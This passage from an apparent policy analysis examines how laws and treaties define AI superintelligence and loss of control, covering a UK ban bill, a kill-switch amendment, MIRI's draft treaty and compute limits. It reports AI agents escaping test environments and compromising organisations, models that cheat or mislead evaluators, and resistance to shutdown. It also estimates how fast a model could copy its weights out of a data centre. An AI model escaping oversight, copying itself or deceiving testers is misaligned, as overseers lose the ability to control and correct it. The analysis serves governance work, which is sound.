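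The system doesn't have to act on its own to meet the definition of ASI either. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes Sobel's speech introducing the bill, in which he described superintelligence as a rogue power "under no one's command". But an adaptive weapon that obeys a foreign army perfectly might meet the definition, because it can neutralise British forces. The bill uses the word "independently" for certain lesser abilities that ministers would have to regulate. A system has one of those abilities independently if the people involved only play a nominal part, only carry out the system's directions, or otherwise lack "meaningful human direction or control". ControlAI left that condition out of the definition of ASI. This may be deliberate, since a ban that applies regardless of who gives the orders also covers a company that builds such a system to seize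 power.

The exact boundary matters because of the penalties. Anyone who intentionally tries to develop ASI, or recklessly risks developing it, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

Pinsent Masons quotes a slightly different text from the bill as introduced, with "capability" in the singular. A defence lawyer would have only a weak argument that the plural requires a system to have more than one of the five abilities, because under the Interpretation Act 1978 the plural includes the singular, and the reverse, unless the context shows otherwise.

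### The kill-switch amendment

Earlier in 2026, Sobel and ControlAI had proposed an amendment to another bill, on cyber security. The amendment would let ministers order data centres to shut down in an emergency. It too defined superintelligence, a term that, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, covered AI systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

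| | Kill-switch amendment | Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Whose capacity is at stake | "Human oversight", by nobody in particular | Four listed kinds of authority |
| What the system must be able to do | All three things | Any one of five things, with serious damage as a result |
| Must it act autonomously? | Yes | No |
| Scale of the damage | International | The United Kingdom |

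The bill is clearer about who must lose control. The amendment's "human oversight" could mean oversight by the developer, a regulator or anyone else. The amendment also joins its three abilities with "and", so a system that could permanently take over only the British government might not count. However, the word "autonomously" excludes weapons that follow human orders.

The shutdown power had a separate trigger, a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security, as Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported. Ministers would have had to give data centre operators as much notice as possible so the operators could challenge an order in the High Court. This would protect companies from mistaken orders, but it would also give a runaway system time to copy itself.

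Neither proposal had become law by December 2026. The government refused to support the ban on the day Sobel introduced it, although it was considering narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to reconsider. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

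Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave 13 November as the date of the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, and described the bill as unlikely to get much further. The second reading seems not to have taken place that day, since UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists 22 private members' bills for 13 November but not this one.

In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones supported the kill switch for use only as a last resort, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The Cabinet Office rejected it, telling the BBC that the UK could not "simply turn AI off" because people could still develop and misuse systems elsewhere (comments repeated in Mondaq, 2026).

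### What the bill does better than a count

The bill's definition concerns what a system can do, so an official can apply it while the system is still in a laboratory. The bill sets no number of victims, so nobody has to determine whether 50 or 51 people would die. Nor does anyone have to decide whether injuries on Monday and Tuesday belong to a single incident.

It also refers to functions that institutions already have in law. The Security Service Act 1989 sets out MI5's functions, and the Intelligence Services Act 1994 does the same for MI6 and GCHQ. A judge deciding whether a system could stop GCHQ from performing its functions could start with the 1994 Act. The American ban bill and MIRI's draft treaty also define ASI by capability, but they refer to "humanity", whose functions no statute lists. The advantage is smaller for "the Government of the United Kingdom", whose functions range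 from issuing passports to going to war.

Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control through disruption alone, without an AI system gaining control. They cite the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three ways AI could disempower people: by exercising power over them, by undermining their own power to get what they want, or by becoming the main influence on humanity's future. A definition that required a system to *rule* would cover only some of these cases. The phrase "render ineffective" also covers a system that leaves the police unable to communicate and then does nothing else.

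### A general form

Every capacity definition has to settle the same four things, which a simple schema brings out:

*Party p keeps control of a system if action a succeeds within time t with probability at least r.*

The party in the schema might be the developer, the user or a minister. The action might be directing the system, modifying it or shutting it down, the three abilities in the EU Code of Practice. The schema does not refer to victims. If it misclassifies a case, a drafter can see which of the four variables to change.

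A definition by capacity easily covers two cases that a definition based on the amount of harm misses. If a model has copied itself across forty countries and nobody can shut it down, control of it is lost even if the copies have harmed no one. Officials have likewise lost control of a pension system that they can neither correct nor replace, even if its errors are small.

A definition by capacity still needs a boundary for each of its variables, including *p*, the person or group whose control is at issue. In the July breach, Hugging Face could stop the attack but OpenAI, the developer, could not. Control was therefore lost if *p* means the developer, but not if it means anyone who could stop the attack. Chin and colleagues accept this consequence because they hold that control is always relative to a person or group, so one party can have it while another has lost it. To use such a definition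 in a statute, legislators must also specify which party's loss of control triggers the duty.

The action is also ambiguous. When the warehouse robot broke a worker's arm, the supervisor's order had failed for ninety seconds, but the emergency button would have worked at any time. She had lost control if *a* means "stop the robot by an ordinary command", but not if it means "stop the robot by any means to hand". Under the second wording, a company benefits from fitting more than one switch. If each of two switches works 94% of the time and their failures are independent, at least one will work 99.6% of the time. Independence is a big assumption, though, when an AI system that might disable one switch could also disable the other.

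The schema also assumes that somebody tries to stop the system. A developer might be able to stop a system within a minute but never notice a reason to. On 30 November Burnham proposed four international "guardrails" for AI, the first of which includes the principle that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A drafter could likewise cover noticing as well as intervening by measuring the time from when the system first departs from its instructions, rather than from when somebody sends a command. OpenAI's position looks much worse under that definition, since days passed before it connected the attack with its own test.

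### How long may a shutdown take?

The time limit invites the same sorites argument as a number of victims.

1. A system that stops one second after the command is under control.
2. For any number *n*, if a system that stops after *n* seconds is under control, so is one that stops after *n* + 1 seconds.
3. Therefore a system that stops a year after the command is under control.

A year has about 31.5 million seconds, and no single second seems to matter. The drafter can block the argument by writing a limit into the law, such as 60 seconds, as California's legislators blocked a similar argument by writing "more than 50". But a developer whose system takes 61 seconds will think such a sharp limit arbitrary.

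A time limit need not be completely arbitrary, because a drafter can often tie it to something the system could do before it stops. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and the fastest connection out of the data centre carries 10 gigabits a second. Copying the whole model out would take at least 13 minutes, so only a shutdown faster than that is sure to prevent a complete escape. If the developer restricts the connection to one gigabit a second, copying takes more than two hours, and a slower shutdown would be fast enough.

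Even 800 seconds is not a sharp boundary, because the model might compress its weights or start copying before anyone sends the command. A prudent drafter would therefore set the limit well below 800 seconds, though exactly how far below would be a matter of judgement. She could still explain why the limit should be minutes rather than hours, whereas nobody has explained why California set its threshold at 50 victims.

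The right limit depends on what the system does. Thirteen minutes is far too long for a warehouse robot working next to a person. A single limit would fit most systems badly, so a regulator would probably have to set different limits for different uses. This would create more boundaries, each with its own borderline cases, though there would be a specific reason for where each one was set.

### A test with 200 commands

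Somebody has to measure whether a system meets the last letter, *r*, which looks the most precise because it's a number. Suppose an evaluator runs 200 trials in which an engineer sends a shutdown command, and the system stops within the time limit in 188 of them. The success rate is 94%, so the developer has kept control if the law sets *r* at 0.90 but has lost it if the law sets *r* at 0.95.

Even that conclusion is too strong, because two hundred trials give only a rough estimate of the true rate. The 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result) runs from slightly below 90% to about 97%. The true rate might therefore fail the easier requirement or pass the harder one.

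The burden of proof would then decide the case. A developer that had to prove it has control would fail under both requirements, and so would a regulator that had to prove the developer has lost control. A drafter who sets *r* without assigning the burden of proof leaves out what matters most in close cases.

More trials would narrow the interval. If the system stopped in time in 235 trials out of 250, the same 94%, the lower end of the interval would be just above 90%, and the system would meet the easier requirement. Showing that a rate of 94% falls short of 95% would take roughly 2,200 trials, which is tedious but possible for software. This is an improvement on an undefined phrase, because once the law has fixed *r*, the remaining problem is mostly ignorance, which evidence can reduce.

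The average can also hide the cases that matter. Suppose 170 of the 200 trials took place during routine work, and the system stopped in time in all of them. In the other 30, it was copying files to another computer and stopped in time in only 18, which again makes 188 in total. The success rate while copying files is 60%, with an interval from about 42% to 75%, so the developer plainly lacks control there even if *r* is 0.90. These 30 well-chosen trials settle the question that the pooled test left open, provided that the evaluator picked the situations before seeing the results. A good definition would therefore list the situations in which the system has to stop.

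No test could show that a system met a legal requirement of perfect control. Taken literally, Burnham's core principle that humans must "always retain control" over AI systems sets *r* at 1. If the system obeyed all 200 commands, the evaluator could say with 95% confidence only that the true rate was above about 98.5%. That result also applies only to the system tested, not to its successor. The government's AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

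### "Authorities" is a collective term too

A critic could object that the British bill replaces one collective term with another. The UK has 45 territorial police forces, and the definition doesn't specify how many a system must be able to make ineffective, or how much of each. Removing one officer never seems to turn an effective force into an ineffective one.

The list adds a further doubt, because ControlAI joined its four items with "and". Someone might argue that a system has to be able to defeat all four of the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police, which would exclude a system that could defeat the intelligence services but not the army. That is a poor reading, since a sign that lets police cars and ambulances park somewhere doesn't require them to arrive together. Adding "any one or more of the following" would still be worthwhile, because it would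 remove the doubt.

"Authorities" is much less vague than "humanity", though the critic is right that it is still vague. A police force has a chief constable, a staff list, a control room and legal duties. A system that could disable the control room might stop the force from working without touching any officers.

Institutions also measure their own performance. Police in England and Wales are expected to answer 90% of emergency calls within ten seconds. This target already fits the schema, with the force as *p*, answering the call as *a*, ten seconds as *t* and 0.90 as *r*. It would make a bad trigger, because forces have often missed it on ordinary busy days. A drafter could instead set the trigger at a much lower level of performance, such as answering fewer than half of all emergency calls within five minutes over a whole day. The threshold would be arbitrary, but it would be clear what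 it measured and where to find the records.

### What a system "can" do

The word "can" causes more trouble than "authorities". In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976), the philosopher David Lewis observed that he could speak Finnish in one sense, because he had a working larynx and nervous system, but not in another, because he had never learnt it. Whether an AI system can do something likewise depends on which facts people hold fixed.

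Suppose a developer keeps a very capable model on a sealed computer with no network connection. If inspectors treat the seal as fixed, the model can't harm anyone, so it isn't ASI and the developer may lawfully build it, which would defeat the purpose of the ban. If they don't treat the seal as fixed, they have to imagine the model with some other access, which could be almost anything. A much weaker model might be able to neutralise the armed forces if it had the army's passwords and the cooperation of a few generals.

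The incidents of summer 2026 are strong evidence against relying on containment. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment. According to Mondaq, Anthropic's models reached the internet and compromised three organisations because Anthropic and its evaluation partner had misunderstood each other about the test. A sensible drafter would therefore ask what a system could do with the access that a careless employee or an ordinary thief might give it. "Careless" and "ordinary" are vague, but the drafter could replace them with a list of the tools, computing budget, amount of human help and number of attempts.

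Tests can also show that a system has a capacity more easily than they can show that it lacks one. A single escape from a test network shows that the system can escape, but after 200 failed attempts its true success rate might still be as high as 1.5%. The testers may also have prompted the system badly, or it may have misled them. The AI Security Institute has studied what it calls cheating, in which a model pursues something outside its task or against the rules, and its research suggests that cheating could become harder to detect as models improve.

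ControlAI anticipated some of this. Under its draft bill, inspectors could operate and question any system and forbid the developer to watch, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass the test. For the lesser abilities that the bill regulates, ministers could also prescribe methods of evaluation, whose results would be evidence but not conclusive. The bill gives them no such power for ASI itself, so an engineer facing a life sentence would have to work out from the word "can" which passwords, tools and accomplices a jury might assume the system could have.

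### Models that nobody can recall

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run them, and nobody can recall the copies. If *p* is the developer and *a* is shutting down every copy, the probability of success is close to zero from the day of release. Under the schema, even a harmless translation program with published weights is therefore out of control, which is absurd if that classification triggers an emergency order.

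The reply that each user can switch off his own copy does not show that anybody can stop all the copies, which matters if the model is dangerous. Suppose a thousand people each run a copy, and each has a 99% chance of stopping his own, independently of the others. The chance that all thousand copies stop is about one in 23,000. Control would therefore be excellent under a law that tested each copy separately, and almost nonexistent under one that tested the whole set.

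A better reply is to require both that a system has a dangerous capability and that people can't stop it. The British bill does this in its own way. Under the bill, a translation program isn't ASI, however widely it spreads, because it can't neutralise the police. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to the schema as a complete definition than to the bill.

The Cabinet Office's complaint about the kill switch is a version of the same problem. If *p* is a British minister, she cannot shut down a server in Texas, so the UK lacks control of any frontier model that runs abroad. It would be odd to say she has *lost* control, because she never had it. A law that responds to losses of control needs a baseline, such as the control the party had last month or the control the law requires it to keep.

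Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, defended the amendment on narrower grounds. He wrote on X that the UK was not truly sovereign if it couldn't "pull the plug" on threats on its own soil. That is a reasonable but partial answer, since switching off a data centre in Britain would stop an attack launched from it but would not affect copies elsewhere. Sobel conceded in an article for PoliticsHome that the power is "not without its limits", and he gave the threat from superintelligence as the reason a ban is needed as well.

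### The return of severity

The British bill's capacity definition requires "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom", so it still depends on a measure of harm, which capacity definitions are supposed to avoid. Mondaq even describes the bill as defining superintelligent AI by its outcomes. California gives a figure for how severe the harm must be, but the British bill does not.

ControlAI's definition needs the words about damage because some of its verbs are very broad. "Circumvent" means little more than "get around". A phone app that learns where police put their speed cameras helps drivers circumvent the police, so without those words it would meet the definition of superintelligence. Damage is mainly what distinguishes the app from a system that could overthrow the state.

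Burnham said on 30 November that there was evidence AI had assisted a cyberattack that forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. The department is part of the government, so a system that could do this alone, or on a criminal's instructions, could render a relevant authority ineffective in at least some of its functions. Whether the system would be ASI depends on whether a few days without benefit services seriously damage the country's *security*. Most people would probably say no. If the outage lasted three months and people rioted, many would say yes. Somewhere between these cases is a borderline one, where whether someone faces a life sentence could depend on how the definition is read.

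For the same reason, the bill probably doesn't cover the pension system, although the bare schema does. The system has displaced the government in one of its functions, but incorrect pension payments are not obviously a threat to national security.

A supporter of the bill can reply that British law already uses the phrase. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 includes, in its definition of an emergency, war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom. Parliament has also accepted the phrase for an offence that carries a life sentence, since the Computer Misuse Act 1990 allows that sentence for a hacker who causes serious damage to national security or creates a significant risk of it. But a jury in a hacking case can examine what the hacker did and what followed, while a developer accused under the bill might have to defend himself over damage that an unfinished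 system could have done.

A drafter could also use narrower verbs and omit the reference to damage, for example by defining ASI as a system that can prevent a listed authority from performing a listed function for more than 24 hours, despite that authority's efforts to resume it. This replaces a question about severity with one about duration, which is easier to answer. But the 24-hour threshold would give the wrong result in some cases. It would exclude a system that can disable air defences for only twenty minutes, which may be a disaster during a war, and include one that can close a passport office for two days, which is not. Setting different periods for different functions would fix both examples, but the drafter would have to write a long schedule.

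### Which problems go, which move and which are new

| Question | With a count or "humanity" | With a capacity definition |
|---|---|---|
| How many victims? | A number, usually arbitrary | Removed |
| One incident or several? | Vague, unless the law sets a period | Removed, because nobody adds up victims |
| Which people does a collective term cover? | Very unclear for "humanity" | Moved to *p*, where a list of institutions makes it easier |
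| How probable must it be? | "Material" risk, with no figure | Moved to *r*, which tests can estimate |
| How bad must it be? | A count of deaths or dollars | Removed from the schema, but back in the British bill |
| How quickly must people be able to act? | Seldom asked | New |
| One copy or every copy? | Seldom asked | New |
| With what access, and in what tests? | Part of the forecast of harm | New as a condition of the definition itself |

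Definitions by capacity replace the old boundary problems with new ones, but on the whole the trade is worthwhile. Engineers can measure a shutdown time, design a system to meet it, and run more trials when a result is too close to call. They can't do any of this with a forecast of 51 deaths. The worst new problem is the word "can", because testing may show that a system is able to do something but will never quite show that it isn't.

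The British bill defines *p* fairly well by listing four kinds of authority, but it does not specify how long the police would have to be ineffective or how likely a system must be to succeed against them. It also leaves a jury to decide what the police must still be able to do.

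## Can measurable precursors stand in for the definition?

Inspectors can enforce a law using measurable precursors instead of the definition, but officials still need the definition to keep the law up to date. A precursor is an input, activity or behaviour that a law regulates because it comes before the outcome people fear. The usual example is computing power, which inspectors can measure.

### The case against banning an outcome

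Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer who has worked for multinational technology companies, made the legal case for precursors in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (2025). She was responding to campaigns to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Some campaigners define what they want to ban as any AI that could lead to human extinction. Hernandez objected that such a law could not take effect until it was too late, because extinction "leaves no survivors to enforce it".

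This overstates the problem. The law often punishes people for creating risks even when no harm results, as when a drunk driver gets home safely, and MIRI's draft treaty and the American ban bill both define ASI by what a system *could* do. The real difficulty is proving what a system could do. Courts know the dangers of drunk driving from many past cases, but no AI system has ever destroyed humanity, so a prosecutor has no earlier cases to compare with a new one.

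Hernandez would ban specific precursors and make developers strictly liable, meaning without proof of intent or carelessness. She points out that American export law already penalises companies for supplying restricted software without a licence, whatever they intended.

Her main model is nuclear arms control, which she says succeeded by using numbers: 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, and tests with zero yield. These numbers are real, but none is quite a treaty ban. The missile figures come from an informal agreement on exports, and the test ban treaty forbids any nuclear explosion without stating a yield. The 8 kg and 25 kg are "significant quantities", which the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to plan its inspections, and a country may lawfully own tonnes of plutonium. The agency defines a significant quantity as roughly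 the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, so even this threshold depends on a statement of the outcome people fear.

### Fuzzy crimes and irreversible mistakes

Hernandez was partly answering TsviBT, a writer on the online forum LessWrong. In her words, TsviBT had asked whether fuzzy definitions of AGI are a problem "when the legal system uses fuzzy definitions all the time". TsviBT's *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024) compares a ban with the law of murder, which depends on what the killer intended and believed. Courts decide murder cases even though nobody can observe an intention directly. TsviBT also thought a ban would slow research even if people could evade it, because researchers generally want to publish their ideas and do work their society approves of.

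The comparison with murder is inexact because an intention to kill, though hard to prove, is a fairly clear idea, whereas people who knew everything about a system might still disagree about whether it was AGI. TsviBT recognises part of this difficulty, noting that the definition would have to cover a general scientific assistant whose makers insisted it was only a tool.

Hernandez replied that society can survive mistakes about ordinary crimes. If a court confuses murder with manslaughter, the result is tragic for a few people, but a court that wrongly clears a developer of building ASI may never be able to correct the mistake. She also expected a ban to rely on fines, as the EU AI Act does. Companies would then treat it as multinationals treat tax law, complying with the text while defeating most of its purpose. She thought multinationals get away with perhaps 80% of what they attempt,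 and that nobody could accept an AGI ban that is "80% avoided".

The danger of irreversible mistakes is a better argument for caution than for precision. A precise limit that is too high allows the same disaster as a vague word, and the developer also has assurance that the work is legal. One commenter on her post argued for caution, proposing that lawmakers start with a definition that is too broad and narrow it as they learn more.

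Harold, a lawyer working in Tokyo, made the best objection to her preference for sharp lines. He said Japan's tax authority deters avoidance by keeping its lines ambiguous and punishing companies that exploit loopholes in bad faith. It also publishes answers to company lawyers' questions, so honest companies know roughly where they stand. Hernandez worried that developers would move their most dangerous projects to countries with looser rules. Harold answered that any global treaty needs the power to prevent this, and he was right that precise wording would not remove that need. But his approach requires people to trust the authority, and rival governments would have little reason to trust one another's authorities.

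Other commenters discussed what a precise law should list. One recalled that the American ban on assault weapons listed models and features but left more powerful hunting rifles legal, largely because it regulated how guns looked. Another proposed treating every system as AGI unless it was verifiably incapable. Somebody objected that the same method would classify a glass of tap water as a nuclear weapon. Someone replied that the law could avoid this by exempting whole classes at once, such as anything under a kilogram in the case of nuclear weapons, since nothing that light can be one.

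Under TsviBT's post, a commenter described how Chinese dynasties controlled gunpowder through a state monopoly on saltpetre, one of its ingredients. Another suggested that the equivalent for AI might be the chips that do many calculations in parallel.

### How MIRI's treaty gets round its own definition

MIRI's draft treaty also relies on chips, and inspectors will seldom need its vague definition of ASI. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which sets out the text with MIRI's commentary, has three bands for training:

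- Governments must ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³.
- Governments must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ to a new International Superintelligence Agency before they begin, and the agency can monitor or pause them.
- Anyone may carry out a run below 10²² without telling the agency.

For comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model.

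Suppose inspectors find a warehouse containing 1,000 H100s, a common AI chip made by Nvidia. They can establish a serious breach of the treaty in five steps.

1. They count the chips. The treaty requires governments to declare any cluster with the power of more than 16 H100s, and nobody has declared this one.
2. They estimate the computing power used. Suppose the logs show that the chips spent 60 days training a model at 40% of their top speed, which is 990 trillion operations a second. That comes to about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, twice the limit.
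3. They check the agency's records and find no authorisation.
4. They apply the treaty's presumption that unauthorised AI development above the limits has the aim of creating ASI.
5. They conclude that somebody was seeking to develop ASI, which is what the treaty's first article prohibits. Other governments may then respond with sanctions or, as a last resort, military force.

The inspectors never have to ask whether the model could destroy humanity. British drink-driving law similarly has one offence of driving while unfit through drink and another of driving with more than a fixed amount of alcohol in the blood. Police who have a blood test don't need to argue about whether the driver was unfit.

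The treaty doesn't specify whether a developer may rebut the presumption. But the text requires that the aim "shall be assumed" and makes no exception, so the better reading is that evidence of innocent aims makes no difference. If such evidence counted, the owner of the warehouse could claim to have been training a harmless weather model, and the dispute would again be about ASI.

The presumption also works in only one direction. Exceeding the limits counts as seeking ASI, but staying within them doesn't prove that a developer is not seeking it. A developer who found a way to build ASI with 10²¹ operations would respect every limit on computing power and still break the treaty's first article. To prove that violation, an inspector would need the vague definition.

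### Why sixteen chips?

MIRI's commentary derives the limit of 16 H100-equivalents from the limits on training. On realistic but optimistic assumptions, an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach the reporting threshold of 10²² operations and two years to reach the 10²⁴ at which training is banned.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any hobbyist would exceed the limit by accident. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. MIRI thinks data centres with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and probably those with 10,000 too, but clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. MIRI calls its numbers guesses but explains them.

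The treaty's wording leaves a small gap. It requires monitoring for clusters of *more than* 16 H100-equivalents and leaves clusters of *less than* 16 unmonitored, but neither provision covers a cluster of exactly 16. H100s are often sold in servers of eight, so a buyer who wanted to stay just inside the limit might well own exactly 16.

### Compute, behaviour and skills

California's SB 53 also relies on training compute, but its threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a hundred times MIRI's limit. Developers can legally exceed it and face only extra paperwork. The EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ raises a presumption, as MIRI's does, but the developer can try to show that its model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk.

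Compute has the advantage that people can estimate it before a system exists. MIRI would prefer to regulate what systems can do, but accepts that nobody can confidently predict their capabilities before training.

Behaviour is closer to what people fear. The AI Kill Switch Act covers sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, and ignoring a shutdown command will be as worrying in ten years as it is today, however efficient training becomes. But officials can observe a behaviour only once the system is running, which may be too late for the most dangerous systems. Lists of behaviours also contain vague terms. Hernandez suggests autonomous replication, scalable resource acquisition and systematic deception as possible precursors, though only as illustrations. "Autonomous replication" also describes what simple computer worms have done since the 1980s, and "systematic" doesn't specify how much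 deception is required.

ControlAI's draft British bill combines several kinds of precursor. It requires ministers to monitor *resources*, including compute, by making the main suppliers record who uses them, but it sets no figure for compute. Developers must take precautions against improving four *skills*: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. The bill also bans work on *accelerants*, which include automating AI research.

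Like the MIRI treaty, the bill contains a presumption. If a developer's work materially improves one of the four skills, a court must presume a substantial risk that the work could help develop ASI. The presumption is narrower than MIRI's, because the prosecutor must still prove that the developer ignored the risk or unreasonably went ahead despite it.

Another, much broader clause makes it an offence to deliberately engage in activities "designed to facilitate" ASI, which include any designed to produce a material improvement in one of the skills. A security company that trained a model to break into its clients' networks, so that it could fix the weaknesses, might commit an offence carrying a life sentence, even if the model was nowhere near ASI. The jury would have to decide whether the improvement was material, rather than whether the system could defeat the army or the police. The bill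 defines a material improvement as one that an expert would consider a "meaningful increase", so the test is still vague.

| Precursor | Instrument | Consequence | Earliest useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁶ operations | SB 53 | Duties to report and publish | Before training |
| Training above 10²⁴ operations | MIRI's draft treaty | Ban; if unauthorised, presumed to aim at ASI | Before training |
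| Sabotaging a shutdown instruction | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Report and possible shutdown order | While the system runs |
| Material improvement in a listed skill | British bill | Presumption of risk; a serious offence if deliberate | After some training |
| Automating AI research | British bill | A serious offence | When the work begins |

### What a fixed line means after three years

Compute limits go out of date because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a MIRI proposal for a treaty led by the United States and China, uses an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. If the trend continues, a limit left unchanged for three years will become 27 times less strict.

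| Years after the limit is set | Operations needed for what first took 10²⁴ | Time on 16 H100s | Cluster limit needed for the same protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 0.6 |

By the third year, an undeclared cluster could do in four weeks what first took two years. If the agency tried to prevent this by changing only the cluster limit, it would have to monitor people who owned a single H100. SB 53 has the same problem. By January 2029, three years after the law took effect, a company could match the capability of a 2026 model trained with 10²⁶ operations by using about 3.7 × 10²⁴, and the law wouldn't treat the company as a frontier developer.

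The factor of three is uncertain. It comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. That range implies that the compute needed would fall by a factor of between 6 and about 150 over three years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

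They would therefore restrict research into more efficient training as well as the training itself. If this worked, the limits would go out of date much more slowly, but the treaty would need another difficult definition, of which research counts.

### Gaming the line and catching harmless work

Developers can also adjust their behaviour to stay within a limit without becoming any safer. MIRI's limit of 10²³ applies separately to each later training run on an existing model, so twelve runs of 9 × 10²² would each stay under the limit but together add up to more than 10²⁴. The agency would know about them, because runs of that size must be reported, but counting all the training a model has ever had would be safer. SB 53 already does this by adding later modifications to the original training.

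Some improvements use too little computation for either limit to affect them. One commenter on Hernandez's post noted that about four months after OpenAI previewed its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering, university researchers could add a similar ability to an existing model for under $5,000. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, $5,000 buys 2,500 hours, or just under 10²² operations at the chip's standard top speed, which is too few for MIRI's treaty to require a report.

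Its treaty does guard against some evasion. Chips in different buildings count as one cluster if fast connections link them or they work together on a task, and owners may not move chips between sites to avoid monitoring. The treaty also restricts research into training methods that use many scattered computers.

The same rules also cover harmless work. MIRI counted between 50 and 100 existing models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, none of which had caused human extinction. If a hospital trained a new model of that size to read X-rays without permission, it would be presumed under the treaty to be trying to build superintelligence. The agency's governing council can exempt medical technology, self-driving cars and other safe uses, but only by a two-thirds vote. The restrictions on research also cover improvements to general training methods that make AI more efficient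 to use, so they might apply to an engineer trying to reduce the electricity that a translation program needs.

These drawbacks are easier to justify when the consequence is a delay than when it is prison. A hospital that has to wait for permission loses some time, but a researcher convicted on the basis of a presumption may spend years in prison for an aim she never had.

### Moving the line

Drafters can let officials change a precursor without renegotiating the whole law, for example by putting technical details in an annex that is easier to amend than the main text. Under MIRI's treaty, an amendment to the articles fails if any member objects, but members can revise the annexes on the council's recommendation.

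Delegated rulemaking is faster still. The legislature or treaty lets an official or agency change specified details within limits. The head of MIRI's agency could change the compute thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The council has fifteen members and needs ten present to meet, so six votes could be enough for approval. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission change its compute threshold, subject to objections from the European Parliament or the member governments. SB 53 only has a state department recommend new definitions each year, so the legislature has to act to change them.

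Periodic review forces somebody to check whether a change is needed. The British bill would require ministers to reassess their precautions at least every six months. At the estimated rate of progress, a compute limit would become about 1.7 times less strict in that time. MIRI's treaty has a general review every three years, which would be far too slow if its agency couldn't change the thresholds between reviews.

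A law can also let a body classify individual systems or projects. The European Commission can decide that a model below the compute threshold poses systemic risk, using criteria such as the model's test results and number of users. MIRI's proposed agency would sort restricted research into banned and monitored projects, and answer researchers' questions about the boundary. This allows for unusual cases, but a developer may have to wait for a decision, and the body has to treat similar projects alike.

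All four methods need a statement of the feared outcome. Suppose the agency finds that models trained with 8 × 10²³ operations have become excellent at designing proteins but nothing else. It can't tell from the 10²⁴ limit alone whether to lower the limit, grant an exemption or do nothing. If the treaty states that the limit exists to prevent systems that could destroy humanity, the agency can at least ask whether somebody could use these models to design a pandemic. ControlAI's draft explicitly requires ministers to publish the threats their rules are meant to address and how each precaution would reduce them.

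The Chemical Weapons Convention shows why a law should keep its general definition even after drafters have made a list. The convention's annex lists particular chemicals for inspectors to monitor, and member states added the Novichok nerve agents in 2019, the year after an attack with one in the English city of Salisbury. Using Novichok as a weapon was already illegal, because the convention's general definition covers any toxic chemical, listed or not, unless it is intended for a permitted purpose.

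A vague statement does less harm as a guide for revising limits than as the trigger, because officials revising a limit can take expert advice and leave a wide margin. It can still cause disputes, since a government that wanted higher limits could insist on the narrowest reading of "destruction". But council members who read the word differently could vote for the same limit, as long as both sides wanted to stay well away from the outcomes described by either reading.

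## How much vagueness will courts and treaty parties accept?

Courts accept considerable vagueness in a duty to report but much less in the definition of a crime. American judges can strike down a criminal law for being too vague, and European judges ask whether the accused could have foreseen how the law would apply. Governments negotiating a treaty often choose vague words on purpose. Nobody can strike down a treaty for vagueness, so its parties remain bound by the terms they left unclear.

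### The clause that failed in *Johnson*

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking away a person's liberty without due process of law. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, a criminal law breaches this rule if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if police and prosecutors can apply it more or less as they please.

*Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned the Armed Career Criminal Act. A felon caught with a gun normally faced up to ten years in prison, but the Act set a minimum of fifteen for those with three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. It defined violent felonies to include burglary, arson, extortion, crimes involving explosives, and any felony that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Samuel Johnson had been convicted of possessing a short-barrelled shotgun, and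 the trial court counted that conviction as a violent felony under the final clause.

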